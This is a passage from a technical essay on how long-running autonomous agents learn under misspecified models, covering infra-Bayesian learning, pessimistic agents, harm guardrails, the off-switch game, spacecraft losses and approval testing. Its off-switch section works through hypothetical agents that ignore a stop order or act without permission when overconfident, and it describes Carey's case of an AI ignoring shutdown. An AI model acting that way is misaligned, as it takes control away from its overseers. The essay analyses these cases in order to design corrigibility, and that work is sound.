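Lanzani proves that, for any decision problem and any small tolerance, c can be chosen so that the agent's long-run average payoff is within that tolerance of the most it could guarantee whatever happened. With the same c, an agent with a nearly correct model does almost as well as a correctly specified Bayesian, though that Bayesian may still hold a self-confirming belief. An agent that trusts its posterior completely does not achieve the first result in some problems, and one that always uses maxmin does not achieve the second.

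However, the concern falls too soon for an agent whose data come only from familiar conditions. If hypothesis A is right about gentle ground, the LLR averages about 0.5 however long the record is, because the best-fitting failure rate fits the data better than the true one only by fitting chance variation. With c = 0.02, λ is then about 25/t. After 100 gentle crossings, λ is 0.25 and the vehicle refuses to cross the steep slope. After about 900, λ falls below 0.028 and the vehicle would cross, although it has learned nothing more about steep ground.

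The average also makes an old agent slow to become cautious again. If half of all steep crossings fail, each one adds about 1.6 to the LLR. About three steep crossings would then push λ back above 0.028 after 10,000 gentle ones, but it would take about 34 after 100,000.

Lanzani's guarantee allows this, because losses in any finite number of crossings don't affect a long-run average. The proofs also assume that the agent considers only its next payoff, and that each action's results have a fixed distribution. A vehicle that can't replace its wheels needs something stricter. The designer could keep a separate λ for each range of slopes and start each one high, so that crossing gentle slopes makes the vehicle less cautious only on gentle slopes.

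Some agents never settle on one policy under Lanzani's rule. In one application, a central bank's model fits the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank becomes less concerned that the model is wrong and tries an aggressive policy. The model fits those results badly, so the bank becomes concerned again and returns to the conservative policy. A vehicle might alternate between gentle and steep ground in the same way, damaging its wheels each time.

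### Omega's two questions

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to set out in 2020, builds a theory of learning on credal sets. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* motivates the theory with a betting game. The game has two yes-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, an excellent predictor, picks which question to ask. The player may bet yes, bet no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

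Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet doesn't influence anything else. Each bet looks worth 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.05 dollars, so he is willing to bet on either question. But Omega knows the answers and can predict both bets. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In every other case, Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His expected result per round is

1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475.

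Changing Bob's probabilities doesn't help. Whatever he believes about how Omega's choice depends on the answers, he must consider one answer to the question he hears at least 50% likely, so he always finds a bet that seems worth 0.05 or more.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set containing every distribution that gives the answers their correct probabilities, however Omega chooses its question. Whatever pair of bets she plans, the set includes a distribution in which Omega asks a question she will get wrong whenever such a question exists. The worst case is therefore −0.475 for betting and 0 for refusing, so she refuses.

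Bob could avoid these losses by adding the hypothesis that Omega predicts his bets, and a monitor would soon detect that he wins a quarter of his bets instead of half. But an agent can't always model something more complex than itself, and Ingrid doesn't need to. If she decided each bet by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would do better than by refusing to bet, because she would win half the time under every distribution in her set and gain 0.05 per round.

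When a planetary rover chooses the route with the highest forecast value, that forecast is likely to be too high, even if the rover's forecasts are unbiased overall. Suppose it forecasts the value of 100 equally good routes, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 unit. If it doesn't correct for the selection, the route it chooses will be about 2.5 units worse than forecast on average.

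### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a partial law, such as "wheels fail on at most 5 percent of gentle crossings", that leaves the rest of the environment unspecified. According to *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kosoy proved that, for any countable family of such incomplete models that meets certain conditions, a single forecaster converges almost surely to the models compatible with the data.

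For agents that act, regret is the gap between the reward they get and the best reward that the true law guarantees. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that an agent can drive its average regret toward zero if each action's results come from a fixed but unknown credal set. The agent takes the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. An agent can also achieve this in environments with finitely many states, as long as it can always get from any state to any other. Neither infra-Bayesianism nor classical learning theory solves the problem of traps.

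*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) analyses the problem with independent actions as a game against an opponent. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives bounds for a much wider range of problems. Several laws can be true at once, and an agent with low regret does at least about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees. If wheels fail on 1 percent of crossings, "at most 50 percent" and "at most 5 percent" are both true, and the agent eventually benefits from the tighter one. The agent is therefore less pessimistic than the maxmin rule suggests.

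For episodes of H steps in an environment with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy show that total regret after T episodes grows no faster than

H√(S³AT),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the average regret per episode falls below 1 unit after about 400,000 episodes, compared with about 40 million under the best earlier bound. At one episode a day, 400,000 episodes would take over a thousand years. The upper and lower bounds don't match, and the algorithm is too slow for practical use. They leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve regret that grows as √T. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up the question of computing cost for bandits, the simpler setting in which each choice stands alone.

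*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent, built for simple repeated choices. One of two options gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In a "risky" world, the option with the higher reward rate also sometimes gave a penalty of 1,000 units. The agent prepared for the worse case without assigning a probability to being in a risky world.

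| Worlds and agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky, infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky, Bayesian with the correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky, Bayesian expecting 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky, infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky, Bayesian with the correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped only when the Bayesian's prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds it led to a large regret of 39.6, which is what an agent would lose by choosing the worse option 99 times. Aryal and colleagues add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, and that they have not yet extended the agent to large hypothesis classes or multi-step decisions.

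Low regret also doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour when things go better than any of the agent's laws can explain. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns and then has a run of unexplained good luck. A hostile environment would hardly give the agent so much just to trick it into touching the stove, so this history is practically irrelevant under every law. A policy that touches the stove at that point can still have low regret under all of them. The post calls the general guarantees proved so far "pretty weak".

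### Pessimism with a mentor

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter use the posterior to determine the set in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent adds world-models to the set, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then plans for the worst model in the set. If β were 95 percent, the survey vehicle would consider only hypothesis A and cross the steep slope. At 99.5 percent, it would also consider B and go around.

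Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a kind that has not happened before. The proof requires the model class to include, for any such event, a model that matches the true world until the event happens and gives the lowest possible reward from then on. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth, so a high enough β keeps it in the group and the agent avoids the event. The same mechanism that trapped the agent with the dogmatic prior protects this one.

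Such an agent would also avoid harmless novelties, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy that engineers already know to be safe. It does this when the mentor seems likely to do better than the agent's worst-case plan. Whatever the mentor does becomes a precedent. Over time the agent's performance at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. Both results assume that the true world is in the model class, and the ideal agent needs unlimited computing power.

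### Bounding the chance of harm

Bengio and colleagues use a similar idea to build a *guardrail*, a separate check that rejects an action if its probability of harm might be too high. When observations are independent and no two theories predict the same data, the guardrail finds the theory that maximises

posterior probability × probability of harm.

The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. With enough data, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true one. This result doesn't apply to the survey vehicle, because theories A and B predict the same data on gentle slopes. The product is 0.0099 under A and 0.005 under B, so the guardrail picks A and reports a limit of 1 percent on the probability of harm. If B is true, the real probability is 50 percent.

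A second result holds even when observations are dependent and the data can't separate the theories. If the true theory is in the class, the chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. A guardrail can therefore consider every theory whose posterior is above a floor set this way and use the highest probability of harm among them. With δ at 5 percent and a prior of at least 1 percent for the true theory, the floor is 0.05 percent. B is still well above it, so the guardrail reports a 50 percent probability of harm and blocks the crossing.

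This guarantee requires a lower limit on the true theory's prior, which nobody knows in practice. With a million equally likely theories, the floor would be 1 in 20 million, and almost any theory that the evidence hadn't refuted could block an action. The designer also needs a definition of harm that every theory can evaluate and a computer that can search the theories. Neither bound holds if the class of theories omits the true one.

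### Letting people say no

An agent that is unsure whether an action is good has a reason to let someone who knows more stop it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed this reason in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Let U be the action's value to the person, which the robot doesn't know. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, asking is worth

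E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

more to the robot than its best choice without asking. This is never negative, and it is zero if the robot is certain whether U is positive.

Suppose engineers know whether A or B is true. Crossing the steep slope is worth 4 units under A and −45 under B. A vehicle at even odds expects −20.5 from crossing, so on its own it would go around, which is worth 0. If it asks the engineers first, it can cross under A and go around under B, for an expected value of 2. The vehicle with 99 percent on A expects 3.51 from crossing and 3.96 from asking, so it values asking at only 0.45. A vehicle that has ruled out B expects to gain nothing by asking, even if B is true.

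People also make mistakes. If the vehicle that assigns 99 percent probability to A estimates that the engineers are wrong 15 percent of the time, an order to stop raises its probability for B to only 5.4 percent. The vehicle still values crossing at about 1.3 units, so it ignores the order. It would obey only if it estimated their error rate at below about 10 percent.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) shows that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that correctly infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order. But if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot may treat sensible orders as mistakes. The paper suggests that a robot should obey at first and record how often it would have disobeyed. Frequent disagreement during this period suggests that its model is faulty, in which case it should keep obeying.

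Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes a stronger objection. Carey constructs cases in which a programming error in the robot's reward function removes its reason to obey a shutdown command, so the error that makes shutdown necessary can also make the robot ignore the command. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on the whole prior and reward function being right. Simple attempts to add such a guarantee to an agent that learns values have their own difficulties.

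Carey's objection seems to rule out relying on uncertainty alone to make a long-lived agent defer. A misspecified agent usually becomes more certain as its record grows, so its reason to defer weakens during the mission whether or not its beliefs are right. The designer can keep uncertainty as a reason for the agent to ask, but should make obeying a stop command a fixed rule that the agent's estimates can't override.

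### Evidence that widens belief

Agents that use credal sets have a further problem, called *dilation*, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993. Suppose a vehicle assigns a probability of 50 percent to a pass being open. A sensor reports whether the pass is open, but its accuracy, r, could be anything from 10 to 90 percent. If the sensor reports "open", the probability that the pass is open is r. If it reports "blocked", the probability is 1 − r. Either way, the vehicle's probability widens from exactly 50 percent to a range from 10 to 90 percent.

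Suppose trying the pass gains 3 units if it is open and loses 2 if it is blocked. Before the report, trying it is worth 0.5. After either report, the worst case is

0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.5,

so the vehicle stays put. It can foresee this, and would do better by its own standard if it switched the sensor off.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of the value its plan would have had in them. If the vehicle plans to try the pass whatever the sensor reports, a high r raises the plan's value after an "open" report and lowers it by the same amount after a "blocked" report. The plan's total value is 0.5 for every r, so the vehicle keeps to it. The update requires the agent to evaluate whole plans instead of single actions, which is much harder over decades.

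Caprio (2025), in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, uses fixed-point theorems to study whether a credal set settles under repeated updates. *linear infra bayesian bandits* reports that the regret bound depends on geometric properties of the credal sets that have no counterpart in classical theory, and that sets defined by conditional probabilities behave well. A designer may therefore do better to specify "if the slope is below 10 degrees, failures are between 0.5 and 2 percent" than to draw an arbitrary region around a favourite model.

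### When nobody answers

If a request for help takes 48 hours to answer and the vehicle loses 0.25 units for each day of waiting, it loses 0.5 units by asking. The vehicle at even odds still asks, but the vehicle with 99 percent on A would gain only 0.45 from asking, so it crosses without permission. The designer can prevent this by basing the duty to ask on the observed conditions instead of the posterior, so that any slope above 10 degrees requires permission.

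With a 48-hour delay, a vehicle that waits for each answer can ask only about 180 questions a year. Engineers would save time by answering for a whole class of slopes at once. The vehicle also needs a safe action to take while it waits. Stopping isn't always safe, for example in a shadow where its battery can't charge.

Contact may also end permanently. Spacecraft often carry a timer that starts a stored routine if no command arrives for a set period. That routine can serve as Cohen and Hutter's mentor, but it can't learn anything new about steep slopes. If it never allows the vehicle onto slopes steeper than 10 degrees, the vehicle will stop for good at the first one it can't avoid, and it has about a 60 percent chance of meeting one within thirty years. The designer has to decide before launch whether the vehicle may then try the slope on its own judgement.

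## Testing and approving a system meant to run for decades

Before launch, the people who decide how far a machine may act on its own judgement need evidence about the whole system, including its sensors, safe mode and operators. Most of that evidence comes from tests, which support weaker conclusions about a thirty-year mission than one might expect.

### What a failure-free record can show

Suppose a station runs for 3,000 days, or just over eight years, without a failure. If each day has the same independent chance p of a failure, the probability of no failures in that time is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001, so the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 0.001. At that rate, a thirty-year mission would have about eleven failures on average.

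The bound is about 3 divided by the number of failure-free days. To show with 95 percent confidence that a thirty-year mission has at most a 10 percent chance of any failure, the station would need about 312,000 failure-free days, or 850 years. A hundred identical stations could accumulate that many days in eight and a half years, but none would have run long enough to reveal a part that wears out in its fifteenth year.

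Bayes' rule doesn't help much if the prior is vague. An agent that starts with all values of p equally likely, and then sees n failure-free days, gives m more such days a probability of

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

By this estimate, a system that has run for 3,000 days without failing has a 50 percent chance of running another 3,000 days without failing, and about a 21 percent chance of running another thirty years. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used this kind of argument to show that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates that people demand of safety-critical software.

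The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. If 100 of the 3,000 days had dust storms, the upper bound on the chance of failure on a stormy day is about 3 percent. At a new site with 50 stormy days a year, the record could not rule out one or two storm failures every year. For a kind of day that never occurred in the test, the upper bound is 100 percent.

### Adding what engineers already know

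A reviewer can reach a stronger conclusion by combining the test record with other knowledge, as long as the result shows how much depends on each. *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does this while the robot is working. The method calculates a range for the rate of each important event, and then a range for the probability that the mission succeeds.

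For events that happen regularly, such as a failed attempt at a task, the engineers supply a prior rate λ₀ and say how many hours or minutes of observation, t₀, their opinion is worth. After n events in time t, the estimate is

(t₀λ₀ + n)/(t₀ + t).

Experts rarely agree on λ₀ or t₀, so Zhao and colleagues accept a range for each and calculate the lowest and highest estimates. Suppose experts expect 0.01 to 0.03 failed attempts a minute, and their opinions count as much as 50 to 200 minutes of observation. If a robot fails four times in its first 100 minutes, the estimate is between 0.020 and 0.037. If it continues at the same rate for 1,000 minutes, the range narrows to between 0.035 and 0.040.

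Estimating the rate of catastrophes requires a different method, because a robot that is still working has never had one. The engineers give only a few probabilities, such as a 90 percent chance that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 a day. Many priors fit that statement, so the method updates all of them on the failure-free record and finds the lowest and highest average rates that result. In this example the lowest is zero, and the table gives the highest after 3,000 failure-free days.

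| Engineers' confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 a day | Highest estimate per day | Failures expected in thirty years, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000103 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 0.000023 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.000011 | 0.12 |

The record alone allowed for eleven failures, so most of the improvement comes from the engineers' confidence. But without the record, the estimate would have no upper limit, because the engineers haven't specified how high the failure rate could be if they are wrong.

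Each of Zhao and colleagues' ranges contains only the averages that different priors would give, so their description of the ranges as containing the true rate is too strong. A station with a true rate of 0.0005 failures a day, more than twenty times the limit in the middle row, would still have a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 days without a failure. A reviewer should therefore ask for the evidence behind the 90 percent, as with any other prior.

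The ranges then go into an *interval Markov model*, which lists the states the robot can be in and a range for the rate of each move between them. Suppose a robot cleaning an underwater chain succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a minute, fails harmlessly at 0.020 to 0.037, and causes serious damage at no more than 0.001. The worst-case chance that an attempt ends in damage is

0.001/(0.1 + 0.020 + 0.001) ≈ 0.8 percent.

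If the mission allows no more than a 5 percent chance of damage, the robot may make at most six attempts, which together carry a worst-case risk of 4.9 percent.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains at a floating wind farm and cleans them if necessary. The robot had to keep the probability of catastrophic failure at or below 5 percent and stay within its remaining energy. Within those limits, it tried to clean as many chains as possible. Before each attempt, it updated its ranges and checked the possible plans, 64 at the first chain and 32 at the second. At the third chain, every plan met the requirements at first. After one failed attempt, the most ambitious plan no longer met them, and after a second, three plans failed to meet them. The robot cleaned the chain on its third attempt. By the time it reached the last chain,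 it had cleaned three, skipped one and found one that was already clean.

This shows that a robot can revise its own safety calculation during a mission, but the test was only a simulation of six chains. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows with the number of unknown rates, and that building the model takes expertise. Engineers also fix the list of states before the mission, and updating the rates can't add a missing state, such as the robot getting tangled in a chain.

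### Three spacecraft losses

Leaving out possibilities of this kind has destroyed real spacecraft. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity estimated its motion with an extended Kalman filter, an approximate Bayesian method. Alberico, Delaune and colleagues note in *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024) that the system assumed flat terrain. The helicopter was lost over steep and nearly featureless sand ripples.

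The navigation system started to struggle on flight 70, two flights before the last, although its performance was still within the range of past experience, according to a SpaceNews report on a briefing by the project's engineers. Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design limit. The helicopter seemed undamaged, so operators planned flight 72 as a short vertical hop to work out where the helicopter was. JPL found that the system ran out of features to track about 20 seconds after takeoff, and the flight ended 12 seconds later.

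Nobody on Earth could have corrected the estimate in that time. The engineers think the slopes may have contributed, and they can't rule out fatigue or hidden damage from flight 71. Alberico and colleagues have designed a navigation system for a proposed successor and tested it in simulations of Martian canyons. The system doesn't assume flat ground, but it still needs visual features to track, so it wouldn't by itself solve the problem of bare sand.

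Japan's X-ray satellite Hitomi broke up in March 2016, 38 days into a planned three-year mission. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, traces the loss to a false estimate of the satellite's rotation. A Kalman filter combined frequent gyroscope readings with less frequent ones from a star tracker, a camera used to determine the satellite's orientation from the stars. The filter also estimated the gyroscope's *bias*, the rotation it registers when the satellite is still.

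After each turn towards a new target, a reset made the bias estimate jump, and star-tracker readings quickly brought it back to normal. On 26 March the star tracker dropped out just after the reset, leaving the estimate at 21.7 degrees an hour. The software calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating and used the reaction wheels to counter this, which set the satellite turning. The star tracker was working again about four minutes later. But the designers had set the software to ignore its readings whenever they differed from the filter's calculated orientation by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the error passed that limit in under three minutes, so the software kept rejecting the correct readings.

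A separate sun sensor could have revealed the error. The designers had left it out of this check because its narrow field of view might have interrupted observations unnecessarily. Ground stations received abnormal data on three passes over the next six hours, but nobody corrected the satellite's attitude. When its wheels neared their limit, it switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. An operator had entered some of the thruster settings with the wrong sign, and nobody had tested them in the simulator. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels broke off.

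The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in a similar way (ispace, 2023). As the lander passed over a crater rim, its measured altitude suddenly rose by about 3 km. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and rejected all further altitude readings. The lander calculated that it had reached the surface when it was still about 5 km up. Nobody corrected the estimate, and the lander continued to descend slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell. ispace had changed the landing site after its critical design review, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new approach. The company's account doesn't identify the type of estimator, so this may not have been a Bayesian failure in the strict sense.

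Both teams had their software reject wild readings to protect the spacecraft from bad data, which is normally sensible. But if a working sensor gives one wild reading in a hundred, independently each time, the probability of three in a row is one in a million. A run of rejections therefore means that either the sensor has failed or the estimate is wrong, and more readings from that sensor may not show which. The software then needs other evidence. Hitomi could have used its sun sensor, and a lander that calculates its altitude as zero can check whether it touches the ground almost immediately.

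### How long robots have run

Ground robots have provided some evidence about longer operation in places that keep changing. In the European project STRANDS, Nick Hawes and colleagues ran mobile robots in security and care settings. They reported in 2017 that the robots had operated for a total of 104 days and covered 116 km over four deployments. A thirty-year mission would last about a hundred times as long as all four deployments together.

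A robot's map gets out of date as its surroundings change. In *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments*, Halodová, Dvořáková and colleagues (2026) compared ways of maintaining maps over three months outdoors, in work they first presented in 2019. A person guided the robot along a path once, and the robot then repeated the path by matching its camera images to stored features.

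A map that never changes gradually stops matching the scene. Replacing the whole map on every trip keeps it current, but each new map includes the robot's small error in position, and these errors accumulate. If each trip adds a random error of 1 cm, the typical error after 10,000 trips is 1 metre, or 100 metres if the errors are all in the same direction. One failed match can also fill the map with features in the wrong places. The most accurate methods in the comparison learned regular cycles in the scene and predicted which features would be visible at a given time. Three months is too short to test such predictions on yearly cycles.

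More recent work hasn't closed this gap. Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues (2026), in *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments*, list maintaining maps over a robot's lifetime as an open challenge and find a lack of tests that judge a map by how well the robot does its job using it. The AgiBot Yuanzheng Research Team (2026), in *Learning to Live*, want a robot to know a building better on its hundredth day than on its first, but they tested the complete system on only 24 hours of replayed video from a real robot.

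People still intervene often. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes household robots that need human confirmation or adjustment during a task. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Perseverance rover drives, selects some targets and schedules activities by itself, but only for a limited time before its team responds on the next Martian day. People still plan the larger objectives and handle unusual problems.

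No learning agent has run unattended for decades. The Voyager probes have lasted that long, but they don't learn, and engineers have kept sending them commands and fixes. In 2024, engineers restored Voyager 1's data by moving software off a failed memory chip. A reviewer who approves a learning agent for thirty years of use is therefore extrapolating from months of operation, mostly with people nearby.

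### Agents built on language models

Many new agents use a language model to interpret their surroundings and choose actions. Such a model has no list of hypotheses or prior that a reviewer can read, so researchers test whether its answers change as Bayes' rule requires.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Gupta and colleagues had language models predict flips of biased coins. The models began with poor priors, and telling them a coin's bias didn't reliably correct this. After seeing enough flips, the models overcame their poor priors and updated their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the priors.

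Models did less well when the inference was less direct. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to a user whose preferences they had to learn over several rounds. A Bayesian program kept improving as it saw more choices, but most of the language models improved little after the first round. Training the models to imitate the Bayesian program worked better than training them on the correct answers, even though the program's early guesses were often wrong. The improvement carried over to hotel bookings and online shopping.

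Another test comes from the martingale property behind Dawid's theorem. If a Bayesian agent assigns an event a probability of 70 percent but expects further reasoning to raise it to 80 on average, it should already assign 80. *Martingale Score* (He et al., 2025) found that language models often break this rule, because further reasoning tends to push them towards the view they already favoured. An agent that reasons at length before acting may therefore grow more confident because of the reasoning itself, without any new evidence.

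These experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Imran and colleagues found in 2025 that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem, so newer ones may well do better. The failures are still a good reason to test the model an agent will use.

Untested conditions are a problem for every agent, including one that updates incoherently and so isn't covered by convergence theorems. The survey vehicle's gentle crossings can't show whether the failure rate at 20 degrees is 1 percent or 50 percent. Any method that uses only that record must give the same forecast in both cases, and in at least one it will be wrong by 24.5 percentage points or more. Better updating can't remove this error, although a model trained on text about wheels and soil may start with a better prior.

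Designers can keep safety-critical estimates outside the language model. Touma and colleagues use language models to help choose where a lander's arm should take samples, but a separate program based on an engineering model detects and locates faults. A reviewer can inspect that program's assumptions much more easily than a language model's. Reviewers should treat a new version of the language model as a new agent, since the old version's forecasting record may not describe how the new one behaves.

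### A review sequence

Before approving an agent, the reviewer needs an operating range stated in conditions the machine can measure. For the survey vehicle, these would include slope, temperature, dust and wheel wear, and the tested combinations of them. Ingenuity's range would have needed a minimum number of trackable features on the ground. The approval should also specify the site, software version and control settings, because changing any of them may take the machine outside the tested conditions. Under this rule, ispace's new landing site would have required a new review.

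The operator can then extend the range in stages, each with a pass mark set in advance. Crossing a slope gains the survey vehicle 5 units and a wheel failure loses it 100, so crossing is worthwhile only if the failure rate is below 5 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below this limit, the vehicle must make 59 crossings without a failure. This test would reject 45 percent of vehicles whose true failure rate is 1 percent. Allowing one failure in 93 crossings gives the same confidence and would pass 76 percent of them. The trial ends at the second failure, which comes after four crossings on average if half of all crossings fail.

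Passing a test at 12 degrees extends the approved range only to 12 degrees. The first trials at each stage should take place on a test bench or with a vehicle the mission can do without.

Throughout the mission, the agent should keep its raw data, including readings that its filters rejected, so that engineers can test hypotheses they think of later. It should also record each forecast before the outcome is known, along with the software version that produced it. At 1,000 four-byte numbers per crossing, simple measurements from 10,000 crossings take only 40 megabytes. Images take far more space, so the agent may have to choose which ones to keep. AgiBot's system stores selected images alongside its written descriptions, so it can look for details that the descriptions left out. Some of the images should be chosen at random, because an agent that uses its model to choose all of them may discard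 the evidence against that model.

People outside the operating team should audit the agent on fixed dates. They can refit its model under other priors, run the planned calibration tests and compare recent conditions with the declared range. The interval between audits can be based on how long the slowest dangerous error takes to reach the mission's limit. If a thermometer may drift by 0.1 degrees a year and the mission can tolerate an error of 0.5 degrees, someone must compare it with an independent reference at least every five years. Auditors also need to hear about faults that seem minor. Hitomi's star trackers had behaved unexpectedly 19 times before the final incident, but the control team made no substantive report of this to the safety staff at its institute.

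The last part of the approval sets the conditions for suspension. These could include leaving the declared range, a run of rejected readings, disagreement between independent sensors, an alarm from the monitoring system or a missed audit. At least some of these conditions must not depend on the estimate they are meant to check. Ingenuity's landing at five times its design speed could have met such a condition. Its operators might still have decided to fly again, since a grounded helicopter can't explore, but they would have had to weigh that decision explicitly.

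Suspension can be partial. After a missed audit, for example, the survey vehicle could keep working on slopes it has already passed but stop extending its range. For more serious faults it needs a safe mode, and engineers must retest it after every change to the machine. Hitomi survived for more than six hours with a false estimate of its rotation, but broke up within about half an hour of switching to safe mode.
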